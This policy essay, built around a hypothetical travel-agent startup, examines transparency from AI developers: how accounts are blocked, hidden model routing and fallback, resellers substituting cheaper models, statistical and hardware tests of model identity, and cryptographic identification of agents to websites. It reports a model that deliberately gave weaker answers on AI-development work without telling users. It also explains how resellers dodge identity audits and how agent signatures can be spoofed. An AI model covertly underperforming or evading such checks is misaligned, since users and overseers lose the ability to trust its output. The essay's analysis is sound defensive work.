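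A developer that classifies requests by login tokens, client names, telemetry and traffic patterns can publicly list those four kinds of signal. Farefinch could then check that its harness identifies itself correctly and that its test system doesn't behave oddly. It would also know what kinds of data it is giving the developer, which it may have to explain to its own customers.

A developer that blocks a customer's key should explain why. If Farefinch's key stopped working and the developer cited only a "policy violation", its six employees would not know what to investigate. If the developer instead told them that traffic on the key resembled resale of access, and named the rule and the time, they could check at once whether somebody had stolen the key. European rules already require many online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a business user. The developer may sometimes need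 to delay the explanation, for instance while it investigates fraud, but it can still confirm that the block is deliberate and not an outage.

**Developers should say how to appeal a restriction.** In February, OpenAI told Pro subscribers that it would inform them of temporary restrictions, that they could contact support if they suspected a mistake, and that it would restore access if it found no violation. That is a good start for an individual, but a business whose product has stopped working also needs a deadline for the reply and a reviewer who can see more than the automatic decision. On its legal page, Anthropic refers questions about permitted logins to its sales team. That may suit a builder planning a product, but it would be an odd place to contest a block.

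The developer should state whether its own agent gets lower prices, higher limits, earlier access to new models or priority when capacity is short. There can be good reasons for a difference, such as better caching, and disclosure does not forbid it. But Farefinch is buying from a company that could launch a competing travel agent next month. If that agent came free with a subscription while Farefinch paid by the token, Farefinch would want to know before it signed a long lease. Prices and limits are easy to compare in public, but the cost of serving each client is commercially sensitive, and checking it would require access to the developer's accounts.

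### Would publishing detection criteria help abusers?

Developers can object that every detail they publish about detection also reaches the people they are trying to detect. Some of those people resell subscriptions, and others work for companies that copy models through distillation, which means collecting a large number of a model's answers and training their own model on them. These companies have money and patience, and will read a disclosure page more carefully than Farefinch will.

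The objection applies strongly to publishing thresholds. If a developer announced the exact volume of requests that triggers a review, resellers and copiers would learn how much they could do unnoticed. Honest builders would gain little, because most of them stay far below that volume. The objection also applies to publishing how much weight each signal carries, and to revealing any signal that works only because nobody knows about it.

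Naming categories of data reveals less than giving exact numbers. People already know that a web service can see network addresses and count requests. OpenAI publishes a list of such data for its sign-in system, and Sottiaux publicly named reselling and sharing as triggers without giving a number, so OpenAI evidently thought it could safely reveal that much. But a label as broad as "security signals" can hide as much as it reveals, and a developer might list only that phrase and claim to have complied.

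How much a developer should disclose about its criteria also depends on what it uses them for. A rule that determines what customers pay should be fully public, because customers can't budget for a price that depends on a secret test. Anthropic did this in May, when it told subscribers which uses would draw on the plan and which on the new credit. The case for secrecy is much stronger when the developer is looking for stolen accounts or copied models, but developers should not be able to use that argument to keep a billing rule vague.

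Giving individual customers reasons for a block carries another risk, because someone with a hundred accounts could compare the reasons given for each and learn more than any public page would reveal. Developers can reduce this risk by naming only the rule and the broad category in the first message, and by giving more detail to businesses whose identity they have checked. Some information will still leak, but that seems acceptable when the alternative is to leave an honest company guessing why its product has stopped. A developer under heavy attack might reasonably disagree.

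Developers could give an independent auditor information that should not be public, including the thresholds and a sample of past blocks. The auditor could then estimate how often the system blocks honest customers and how many blocks the developer reverses on appeal. The auditor could also run the developer's own agent and an outside harness through the same tasks, to see whether the system treats similar traffic alike. That would test the claim of favouritism much better than arguing about motives would. The arrangement has weaknesses, since developers change their thresholds often and an auditor paid by the developer may be reluctant to criticise it. The auditor would at least need to see the history of threshold changes and publish overall error rates without revealing the thresholds.

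Farefinch does not need the thresholds either. Before a new release, it might run 5,000 practice bookings overnight, which could look to the developer much like someone collecting answers in bulk. Farefinch needs to know that the developer looks for bulk collection, and it needs a way to tell the developer about the test in advance.

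## How can an agent's builder know which model it is getting?

Farefinch's 5,000 practice bookings test whichever model answered them. If a different model answers Ana's request a month later under the same name, those results may no longer apply, and Farefinch might not learn of the change until a customer reports a ticket for the wrong day. The developer decides which trained model the name in a request refers to, and a cloud company, router or reseller along the access channel may send the request to a different model.

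### Aliases and snapshots

Some names refer to a model snapshot, a fixed version that should behave the same next year as it does today. Others are aliases, which the developer can point at a newer version whenever it likes. An alias suits someone who always wants the latest model. For an agent, even an improvement can cause trouble. A new version might pause to ask for confirmation where the old one clicked "buy", and Farefinch's harness might treat the pause as a failure and start again. Researchers were tracking shifts in ChatGPT's abilities as early as 2023, according to Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*

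OpenAI promises on its model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that snapshots let builders "lock in a specific version of the model". But the only name it lists there is `gpt-6-astra`, which has no date. OpenAI has used dated names before, such as `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`, and a dated name at least changes when the version does. If OpenAI altered the model behind `gpt-6-astra`, Farefinch would see the same name before and after.

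OpenAI may never do that. It gives new versions new names, and advises builders who use `gpt-6-sol` to read its migration guidance before switching to GPT-6.1 Sol. This is good practice because it lets builders choose when to switch. But Farefinch has to take OpenAI's word that the model behind each name stays the same.

### Routing and fallback

A developer can also choose a model separately for each request. In September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers found that sensitive or emotional conversations were going to a more conservative model than the one they had picked, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. One person's study, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), identified the replacement as `gpt-5-chat-safety`, which OpenAI had not documented.

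OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a similar case to the chat app's in February 2026. In a forum post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a subscriber reported that Codex had become slower and felt different. He turned on its logs and found GPT-5.2 named in a response, although he had been using GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated classifiers send traffic that looks like risky cybersecurity work to the less capable model. The subscriber's log was accurate, but few people read logs until something has gone wrong. When OpenAI wrote that page, only the newest test version of its command-line program displayed a notice of the switch, and the other programs were due to follow within days.

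Anthropic went further when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its 319-page system card (a document on a model's abilities and safety) disclosed that Fable would give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That average is a poor guide to how often any one customer would be affected. Farefinch would probably never have run into the restriction, but a company that builds tools for training models might have run into it every day.

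Anthropic argued that enforcing the limit through its safeguards avoided helping the people most willing to break its terms. Secrecy has some value, because a determined violator who sees a refusal can rephrase the request and try again. But an honest researcher may build on a deliberately weakened answer. The model name in a log would not reveal the problem, because Fable did write the answer. A day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason, according to a company statement in Fortune (2026).

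According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, blocked requests about biology or AI development may now go to Opus 5, and those about offensive cybersecurity to Opus 4.8. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including web search results and files. So Farefinch's agent could conceivably trigger a block by opening a railway's notice about an attack on its ticket machines, even though Ana typed nothing about cyberattacks.

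Fallback is on by default in Anthropic's own apps. API customers have to turn it on, and otherwise receive a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API response after a switch includes a `model` field with the name of the model that answered, a "fallback" block marking where one model took over from another, and a usage record listing every attempt.

A careless builder can still log the wrong model. After a fallback, the API may send later requests in the same conversation directly to the replacement model for about an hour, and those answers don't include a fallback block. If the harness streams an answer and the classifier stops it midway, the opening message will already have named the original model. Farefinch would therefore need to read the usage record for each answer. It should also list up to three replacement models it has tested, because by default Anthropic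 chooses the replacements and can change them.

Farefinch may prefer no fallback, because an agent with a customer's payment card can do more damage by carrying on with an untested model than by stopping. When OpenAI detects suspicious activity, it sometimes temporarily revokes access and returns an error code, `cyber_policy`, instead of falling back to another model. That interrupts the booking, but Farefinch's code can recognise the error and tell Ana that something went wrong.

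### Faults that the developer has not noticed

Developers can disclose their aliases, routing and fallbacks in advance because they choose them, but they can't disclose a fault they haven't noticed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that on 5 August 2025, a bug began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so the bug affected some users much more than others.

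Two more bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, and the other could make the system drop the most probable next token. In all three cases, a log would have recorded the right model name.

Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Its evaluations did not capture the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Misrouting also varied widely by access channel, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock but staying below 0.0004% on Google's cloud. A builder using Sonnet 4 through Bedrock and another using it through Anthropic's own API could reasonably have disagreed about its quality.

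Sometimes the problem is a change in the software around the model. When users complained about Claude in spring 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Agent SDK, and found the API unaffected. If Farefinch had built its harness on that SDK, its agent could have got worse without any change to the model.

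Anthropic could have announced its hidden limit on Fable prominently on the first day, but it could report the 2025 bugs only after it had found them. A disclosure duty should therefore require developers to announce deliberate changes in advance and to publish prompt, dated reports of faults.

### Testing a model by sampling its answers

Outsiders don't have to rely entirely on the name. A model chooses each token partly at random, so it gives varying answers to the same question, and the mix of answers differs between models. Suppose Farefinch asks for a one-letter choice between two similar trains. The true model picks train A 60% of the time, and a cheaper substitute picks it 45% of the time. Farefinch sends the question *n* times to the developer's own API and *n* times to a reseller it suspects. A standard formula gives the number of calls it needs:

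n = [z₁ √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.45 and p̄ is their average, 0.525. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives an honest reseller a 5% chance of failing. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means the test detects a substitute four times out of five. The top of the fraction is about 3.89 and the bottom is 0.0225, so Farefinch needs 173 calls to each endpoint (the address that answers its requests).

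That is cheap, but if Farefinch repeats the test every week, it should expect two or three false alarms a year from an honest reseller. The number of calls needed is also inversely proportional to the square of the difference. If the reseller substitutes the cheaper model in one call out of ten, train A's share falls from 60% to 58.5%, and Farefinch needs nearly 17,000 calls to each endpoint.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, get more out of each call by using 20 to 25 prompts and comparing longer answers. Their test scores how similar two answers are, then compares answers from the same source with answers from different sources:

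distance = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the suspect) − 2 × (average similarity between them)

In the train example, with a score of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the distance is 0.52 + 0.505 − 2 × 0.49 = 0.045. Identical models would give zero, apart from chance variation. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two texts agree. To check whether chance could explain a distance, an auditor can pool the two sets of answers, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split produces a distance at least as large as the real one. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five open models.

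Farefinch can expose a dishonest reseller by comparing the reseller's answers with fresh ones from the developer's API. This comparison cannot reveal a change the developer makes to the model, because the API's answers would change too. To detect that, Farefinch would have to save a set of answers when it first tests its agent and compare new ones against it.

### What audits have found

Providers often compress a model by storing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) less precisely, which saves memory and money. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so they could run the original models for comparison. Eleven endpoints gave a different mix of answers from the originals, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about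 as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed using techniques that can alter answers.

A failed test does not prove deception, because a different setting or a software fault can produce the same result. Together, one of the two disclosing companies, passed every test. Liang co-founded Together, as the paper declares. These results are more than two years old and concern open models, so they are weak evidence of how Bedrock serves Claude today.

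The clearest evidence of substitution concerns "shadow APIs". These resellers offer GPT or Gemini at a lower price, or in countries where the developers don't sell them, without documenting where the answers come from. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested three popular ones, with eight models each, between September and December 2025. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends chosen questions and matches the answers against a database of known models.

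Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched the wrong model, and three more matched the right one unusually poorly. Two services sold "GPT-5" that resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and at least one charged OpenAI's full price. Four of the 11 mismatched endpoints matched a larger or newer model from the same company, including one sold as GPT-5-mini that matched the larger GPT-5. A reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to do that, so some of the mismatches may be routing mistakes or errors by LLMmap. On six test endpoints whose models Zhang and colleagues knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged endpoints that served the advertised model 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time.

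The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are more troubling for anyone who relies on identity checks, because all three resellers passed the fingerprint test but their version answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the real model but reduced or switched off its reasoning to save money. Price did not predict quality either. Farefinch can avoid most of this risk by buying from the developer or a documented reseller. The study does not count OpenRouter or the big cloud services as shadow APIs.

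### What defeats the tests, and what hardware could add

A reseller that expects an audit can pass it in several ways. Cai and colleagues found that when a compressed model replaced the real one in 20% of calls, Gao and colleagues' test detected the substitution no better than chance. Software trained to recognise a model's writing style can tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but it scored only around 50% when distinguishing a model from its compressed version. A reseller can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Asking the model its name is even less reliable, because the reseller can add a hidden instruction to give a different one.

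Farefinch can make its tests harder to spot by writing questions that resemble real bookings and mixing them into its normal traffic. Newer methods are also better at detecting partial substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how unlikely the claimed model would be to give each answer, adjusts for the endpoint's general settings, and counts the answers that still seem unusually unlikely. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It flagged each of the 26 honest endpoints it tested at most 6.9% of the time. But it detected nothing in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

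This method needs the claimed model's weights, so Farefinch cannot use it on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Their developers could run it for a customer or let an independent auditor run it. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes a different method, which checks the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services return.

With hardware attestation, Farefinch could check which model it is getting instead of guessing. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot tamper with. The chip computes a short code from the software and weights loaded there and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. The developer would publish the expected code, which reveals nothing about the weights, and Farefinch would compare it with the code the chip signed.

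Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip. With 64 requests at once, the sealed area reduced total output by about 3% and increased the time to the first token by 16%. Frontier models are much harder to attest. Anthropic spreads a single model across tens of chips or more and uses three kinds of hardware, so these figures may not apply to frontier models.

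Attestation would stop a reseller from passing off GLM as GPT-5. It would not have caught Anthropic's 2025 bugs, since attestation can correctly verify which software a chip is running even when that software has bugs. Nor would it reveal that a model is performing below its ability. It also requires the provider's cooperation, which a dishonest reseller is unlikely to offer, though customers could treat a missing or invalid attestation as a warning.

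### Four disclosures for agent builders

Farefinch needs the exact snapshot's name in every response, a flag whenever another model takes over, a dated log of changes, and notice before a model is withdrawn. The EU AI Act already requires developers to give documentation to companies that build on their models, but documentation written at release does not record which model answered one request in November. A software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program, would not record this either if it named only an alias.

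OpenAI and Anthropic already provide part of this:

| Disclosure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Exact snapshot in each response | API logs name the responding model, but GPT-6 Astra has only an undated name | Response names the model that answered; names in the examples carry no date |
| Flag for routing or fallback | Changed model name in API logs; an error code for some cybersecurity blocks | Fallback block with the policy area where available; later answers may show the switch only in the model name and usage record |
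| Change log | New names and migration guidance for new versions | Status notices and incident reports after faults |

Both companies could easily improve the snapshot field by adding a date or version number that changes whenever the weights do. They could also add a short code for the serving setup. The code need not reveal anything about the hardware, and in August 2025 it would have let Anthropic's customers notice that their bad answers came from one group of servers. The model name in a response is only as reliable as whoever filled it in, and a reseller can enter "GPT-5" whichever model it serves. If the developer signed each response, Farefinch could check the name even when it bought through an intermediary.

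The flag should appear on every answer from a replacement model, including later answers in the same conversation, and it should work on every access channel, which it doesn't yet. *Fallbacks*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, explains that the tool records which model served each answer but ignores the fallback setting on Bedrock and on Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Farefinch would have to write its own retry code and keep its own record on those platforms.

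A useful log would cover new weights, compression, default settings, safety routing and any software that the developer supplies for harnesses. A log of every technical change would be too long to use, and Anthropic probably would not have listed its change of 29 August 2025, which it considered routine. The developer would also add faults to the log once it confirms them, and Anthropic's dated notices in *Model output quality* (2025) are a reasonable example of how to do this. A builder could check its own records against the dates and decide which customers to contact.

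Before retiring a model, the developer should offer the old and new versions side by side for a while. The length of this overlap matters more to Farefinch than the length of the warning, because it can compare the two only while both are available. OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra lists the model's price, limits and knowledge cutoff, but no retirement date. Adding one there would be sensible, even if OpenAI also gives notice elsewhere. Emergencies will sometimes make an overlap impossible, as when an export control directive forced AWS to withdraw Fable 5, so Farefinch should keep a second model tested and ready.

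## How can an agent prove to a website who operates it?

Unlike Farefinch, the railway has no contract to rely on, and it must decide in a fraction of a second whether to answer a request. It can look for an identification signal, which is anything an agent deliberately sends to show that it is an agent or who operates it. The table lists the main kinds, from weakest to strongest.

| Signal | What the railway can check | What stays open | What someone has to publish |
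|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Only that the request contains the name | Whether the name is true | The operator: its exact string |
| Published IP range | That the request came from a listed address | Who was using the address | The operator: an up-to-date list |
| Signed request | That the sender holds a key belonging to a particular web address | The user, her permission, the purpose and the model | The operator: its public key and, ideally, its legal name and a contact |
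| Delegation credential | That an issuer the railway trusts confirmed the user's permission | Whether the agent chooses well within that permission | The issuer: its public key and the format of the credential |

### Names and addresses

Anyone can fake a user-agent string, and even honest operators have a practical reason not to identify their agents with one. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) point out that an agent may drive Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, and may need to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly. This may be why ChatGPT Agent sent the ordinary Chrome string that Willison noticed in 2025.

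An IP address is harder to fake, because the railway sends its reply to the address that made the request. But Farefinch rents its server. The cloud company lists the address as its own, and although Farefinch lists it too, nothing connects Farefinch's list to its business. Another tenant could be using the same address next month. Farefinch could buy its own block of addresses, but Meunier and Major describe this as expensive, slow and a job for specialists, and a block may carry its previous owner's bad reputation. OpenAI and Google can do this easily, but a six-person company probably can't.

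Farefinch could also agree on a password with each website its agent visits. Cloudflare dismissed this idea when it first argued for signed requests, because a builder would have to manage a separate password for each site.

### How a signed request works

Farefinch first creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and puts the public key on its website. Anyone with the public key can check that a signature was made with the private key, but cannot use the public key to make a new signature.

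The general method is RFC 9421, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules, published in February 2024. It lets a sender sign chosen parts of a web request instead of the whole message. The IETF designed it to work even when companies that relay the message change other parts on the way. Web Bot Auth adds rules for bots and agents, including which parts to sign and where to find the public key. Here is a shortened request from Farefinch's agent:

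```
GET /timetable/leeds-edinburgh
Host: railway.example
Signature-Agent: sig="farefinch.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1796378400; expires=1796378700;
    keyid="hT4w..."; nonce="Zk9c..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:mB7x...:
```

In a real request, the Signature-Agent line would give Farefinch's full https address. The agent and the railway go through these steps:

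1. The harness chooses which parts to sign. Here they are the method (GET, a request to read a page), the railway's domain, the path of the page and Farefinch's own address. Web Bot Auth requires only the domain or the full address of the page, plus the Signature-Agent entry if the agent sends one.
2. It adds the time of signing, an expiry time, a fingerprint of its public key, a random value that it will use only once (the nonce) and a tag that marks the signature as Web Bot Auth.
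3. It writes all these values out in a fixed order and signs the resulting text with its private key. The result goes in the Signature line.
4. The railway reads the Signature-Agent line, fetches a file of public keys from a standard location on Farefinch's site, and picks the key that matches the fingerprint. It can save the file for later visits.
5. The railway rebuilds the same text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If someone had changed the path to the booking page, the two texts would differ and the check would fail.

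The expiry time matters because a signature is only text, and a company that relays the railway's traffic could copy it. The two times in the example are 300 seconds apart, so a copy is useless after five minutes. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. The damage a copy can do before it expires depends on what the signature covers. If Farefinch signed only the railway's domain, someone could attach the copy to a request for any page or action on the site. Because Farefinch also signed the method and path, the copy works only for reading the same timetable page again. The railway can prevent that too by remembering each nonce and refusing to accept it twice.

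Web Bot Auth does not require a signature to cover the body of a request, where the agent would put Ana's name and travel date when it fills in the booking form. Farefinch can protect the form by adding and signing a digest, a short code computed from the form's contents. Doing so would be sensible for anything that costs money.

A site can also misidentify an agent if it looks up the key by fingerprint alone. Suppose a fraudster visits the railway under the fraudster's own address, and the railway saves the fraudster's public key. Later the fraudster names OpenAI's address but signs with the same key. If the railway searches all its saved keys for a matching fingerprint, it will find the fraudster's key and record the visitor as OpenAI. OpenAI could not detect this, because the railway would never have fetched OpenAI's file. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the address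 and key together.

If a thief steals Farefinch's private key, Farefinch cannot recall it. Farefinch can remove the public key from its file, but sites that saved the old file will accept the stolen key until they refresh their copy. In Meunier and Major's example file, a copy lasts a day.

RFC 9421 is a finished standard, but Web Bot Auth is still a draft, and its details can change. An IETF working group adopted the draft as an official project on 1 September 2026, according to the document history of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The format of the Signature-Agent line has already changed, and some agents still send the old form.

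OpenAI and Google already sign requests from some of their own agents. Browserbase, which rents out browsers to companies that build agents, has partnered with Cloudflare so that it can sign requests for its customers. If Farefinch and the railway wanted to do the same, they could build on free code for several programming languages and for the Apache web server.

### What a valid signature leaves open

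A signature shows that the sender holds a key that farefinch.example publishes. The signature identifies Farefinch only if the railway knows that Farefinch runs that address. A fraudster could register farefinch-tickets.example, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. Meunier and Major acknowledge that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent" or whether the agent is harmless.

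The railway can still use the signature to recognise a visitor. If requests signed under one address have caused no trouble for six months, the railway can allow that address more traffic. If they have caused trouble, it can block the address. Web Bot Auth is not designed to stop the operator from then setting up a new address, but the operator would lose any trust earned under the old one.

An operator could tell sites more about its agent by publishing a file called a "Signature Agent Card". The IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a format for this file, which lists the agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The railway could easily compare Farefinch's stated request rate with its actual traffic. The stated purpose would be harder to check, because an agent that buys tickets and one that copies fares for a competitor may open the same pages.

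The example request doesn't identify Ana, show that she agreed to a purchase, or identify the model. Farefinch could add a line naming the model and sign that as well, but the railway would learn only what Farefinch had claimed. Farefinch might be wrong without knowing it if a fallback had replaced the model halfway through the booking.

The word "agent" is also ambiguous. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that engineers at the IETF's November meeting discussed the difference between identifying a program and identifying one running copy of it. Many people run the program called "OpenClaw", so the railway could not tell from that name whose copy was visiting. An agent can also create subagents to do parts of a job, and a site may need to know whether a subagent has the same permission as the agent that created it.

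### Delegation credentials

Suppose Farefinch's agent sends a properly signed request to charge the card stored in Ana's railway account. The railway knows which company is asking, but not whether Ana agreed. It could find out from a delegation credential, which is a checkable record of what a user has allowed an agent to do, within what limits and until when. Ana's might include the journey she asked for and her £60 limit.

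The credential would have to come from an issuer that the railway trusts. The railway could issue it itself after Ana logged in and approved Farefinch on a consent screen. Her bank could issue one for a payment, or her phone could sign the record after she unlocked the phone. The credential should name Farefinch's public key, so that a thief who copied the credential could not use it without Farefinch's private key. The railway would then check the issuer's signature, check that Farefinch's private key had signed the request, and compare the booking with the limits, so it could refuse an £85 ticket even if the agent had misread the price.

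The credential would not stop the agent from buying a £59 ticket when a £30 one was available. It also could not show that Ana had read the consent screen before approving it.

The idea has plenty of support. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, calls for permissions and limits that sites can verify cryptographically. But no agreed format exists yet. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals, both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's now feeds into work at the OpenID Foundation, another standards body. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth, the standard behind many of the screens that ask whether an app may use your account. An IETF group is working on another project, AIMS. Requiring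 developers to support any one of these would be premature.

Payment companies have an interest in moving faster because someone has to cover disputed purchases. Cloudflare and Visa developed the Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets payment networks build on Web Bot Auth (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare has also announced wallets that let agents pay for content and services within safety limits (Cloudflare, 2026). *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) describes the wallets' identity feature as optional, so a website might receive a payment without learning who operates the agent.

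### Cloudflare's proposals of November 2026

Web Bot Auth does not cover users. To fill this gap for agents that run in the cloud, Cloudflare proposed a collaborative approach to identifying and managing their traffic in its post of 5 November. Rijo reports that the post starts from an "Intermediation Principle", under which an agent acting between a user and a website should not change their business relationship or anyone's security responsibilities. A website should be able to recognise Ana, serve her, and hold her accountable as if she had visited in person. It should also be able to hold Farefinch accountable, because an agent can work without rest and do many things at once.

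The security half of this principle is easier to defend than the commercial half. Ana should not escape a ban on abusive bookings by using an agent. But it is less clear that she is obliged to look at the railway's hotel adverts, which a human assistant buying the ticket for her could ignore. The distinction matters because one of the tools Cloudflare released that week lets sites block some agents only on pages with adverts. If sites block an agent for commercial reasons because it identifies itself, its operator has a reason to stop identifying it.

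The post also sets out a four-level scale of user identity. A graded approach makes sense because the railway needs different information for different requests. It can show its timetable to anyone. If somebody keeps reserving seats and abandoning them, it needs to recognise that person's next attempt. Before it changes Ana's booking, it needs to know which account is hers.

Cloudflare announced a coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation to develop these ideas into open standards. The coalition will take the work to standards bodies including the IETF. Cloudflare did not name the members, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include agent operators, small websites or privacy groups, or are mainly companies that sell bot management.

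Site owners can already use some of the proposals. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) introduced tools for seeing which personal agents visit a site and controlling their access. Cloudflare's customers can also use a Hashed User ID to act against one abusive user of a shared agent without blocking its other users.

### How to block one account without learning a name

Cloudflare describes its Hashed User IDs as "per-domain identifiers", so a person has one code at the railway and a different one at a hotel. It introduced the IDs together with tools against fake and hijacked accounts, which it designed for login and sign-up pages. An agent that reads the timetable without logging in therefore presumably has no code for the railway to block.

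An agent operator could provide something similar for visits without a login. Farefinch could compute a code for each customer at each website:

code = H(secret, customer's account number, website's domain)

H is a keyed hash function, whose output nobody can feasibly reverse. Ana's code at the railway stays the same on every visit, so the railway can recognise it. Her code at the hotel looks unrelated, and only Farefinch, which holds the secret, can connect the two. Web Bot Auth would let Farefinch put the code in an extra line of the request and sign that line along with the rest.

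Suppose the railway receives 3,000 seat reservations from Farefinch's agent in an hour, and nobody pays for them. Without the codes, the railway can only block Farefinch, which also stops Ana's agent from working. The codes might show that 2,900 of the reservations belong to one customer. The railway can then block that customer's code and report it to Farefinch without knowing the customer's name. Farefinch knows whose account it is and can close it.

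The secret is essential because if Farefinch hashed only each customer's email address, anyone with a list of a million addresses could hash them all and look for matches. The safety identifiers that operators send to OpenAI have the same problem if an operator hashes an email address without adding a secret.

This system depends on Farefinch's honesty. A dishonest operator could give an abusive customer a new code for every request, and the customer could also open new accounts. The railway can reduce the risk by limiting how many new codes it accepts from an operator each hour. If one operator's customers keep causing trouble under new codes, the railway can still use the signature to block the operator as a whole.

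Anonymous credentials would reveal even less. An issuer could give each user, say, 100 single-use tokens an hour, and the agent would use one for each request. The railway could check that a token was genuine but couldn't link it to the others, so it could enforce the limit without recognising Ana from one page to the next. Cloudflare says such credentials could also be used to block one malicious user without identifying anyone, but that the IETF's work on them is at an early stage.

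Farefinch's customers may not need these tokens. If Farefinch obtains the tokens and makes the requests, it could count each customer's requests itself. The tokens help only if an outside issuer enforces the limit, and even then Farefinch has to be honest about how many customers it has.

### Could identifiers make people traceable?

Flanagan worries that signals meant to build trust in agents could let websites link a person's activities across services. Browsers already have this problem, but an agent may reveal more. A list of airline websites someone visited reveals little about them, whereas the instructions behind those visits might show that they have a medical condition, a tight budget and a job interview their employer doesn't know about.

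Better design can deal with much of this. Meunier and Major forbid operators to tie a signing key to an individual, and say that it should stand for a company, a role or an automated service. All of Farefinch's customers would share its signature, and the codes for individual customers would differ from site to site. A delegation credential need not contain a name either. Flanagan notes that a service can verify that an agent has permission to act without knowing who granted that permission. The railway could check that the £60 limit was genuine and ask for Ana's name only when it issued a ticket that needed one.

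But sharing a signature protects people only if enough of them share it. If Farefinch has 50,000 customers, the railway learns very little about Ana from its signature. If it has twelve, or arranges travel for dialysis patients, the signature alone could reveal something private. And even if codes differ between sites, a company that generates them for both the railway and the hotel can connect them unless its system prevents it.

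The objection is strongest for people who run their own agents. If Ana ran OpenClaw on her laptop and signed its requests with her own key, every site she visited would see the same key, which would belong to one person. Meunier and Major forbid this. OpenClaw's maintainers cannot solve the problem by including a shared private key in the program, because anyone could then copy it and sign as OpenClaw.

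Anonymous tokens could help. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* describes PACT, a protocol in which a website that knows a visitor well gives her browser a token. She can show the token to other sites as proof that a real person is behind the session, and the designers intend that sites can't use it to track her. The railway would learn from the token that somebody is responsible for the agent on Ana's laptop, but not who. That is probably enough for reading a timetable, but it might be too little for a site that needs to pursue someone over a fraudulent order.

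### Who decides which agents to trust?

Critics also fear that a few infrastructure companies will decide which agents may use the web. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* argues that if the accepted sign of a good agent depends on one network's registry and policy, new and niche agents start at a disadvantage. Even if Farefinch signed every request correctly, many sites could still block it because it was missing from a list.

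This concern has some basis in how Cloudflare works. To earn the label "signed agent", an agent must generally act for individual users, its platform must sign its requests, and it must comply with a policy that Cloudflare wrote. The label therefore means both that the agent's requests are signed and that Cloudflare approves of the agent. Cloudflare can also withdraw its approval. Its *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes BotBase, a directory of both good and badly behaved bots, and warns that any agent that abuses trust on the company's network "will be unverified".

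In 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers. Perplexity (2025) questioned Cloudflare's competence and argued that it had confused bots with agents that act for users. It said its agents fetch only what a user's question requires, and do not store the pages or use them to train models. Signatures would have shown which requests Perplexity acknowledged as its own, but would not have identified who sent the unsigned ones or settled whether an assistant should follow rules written for crawlers.

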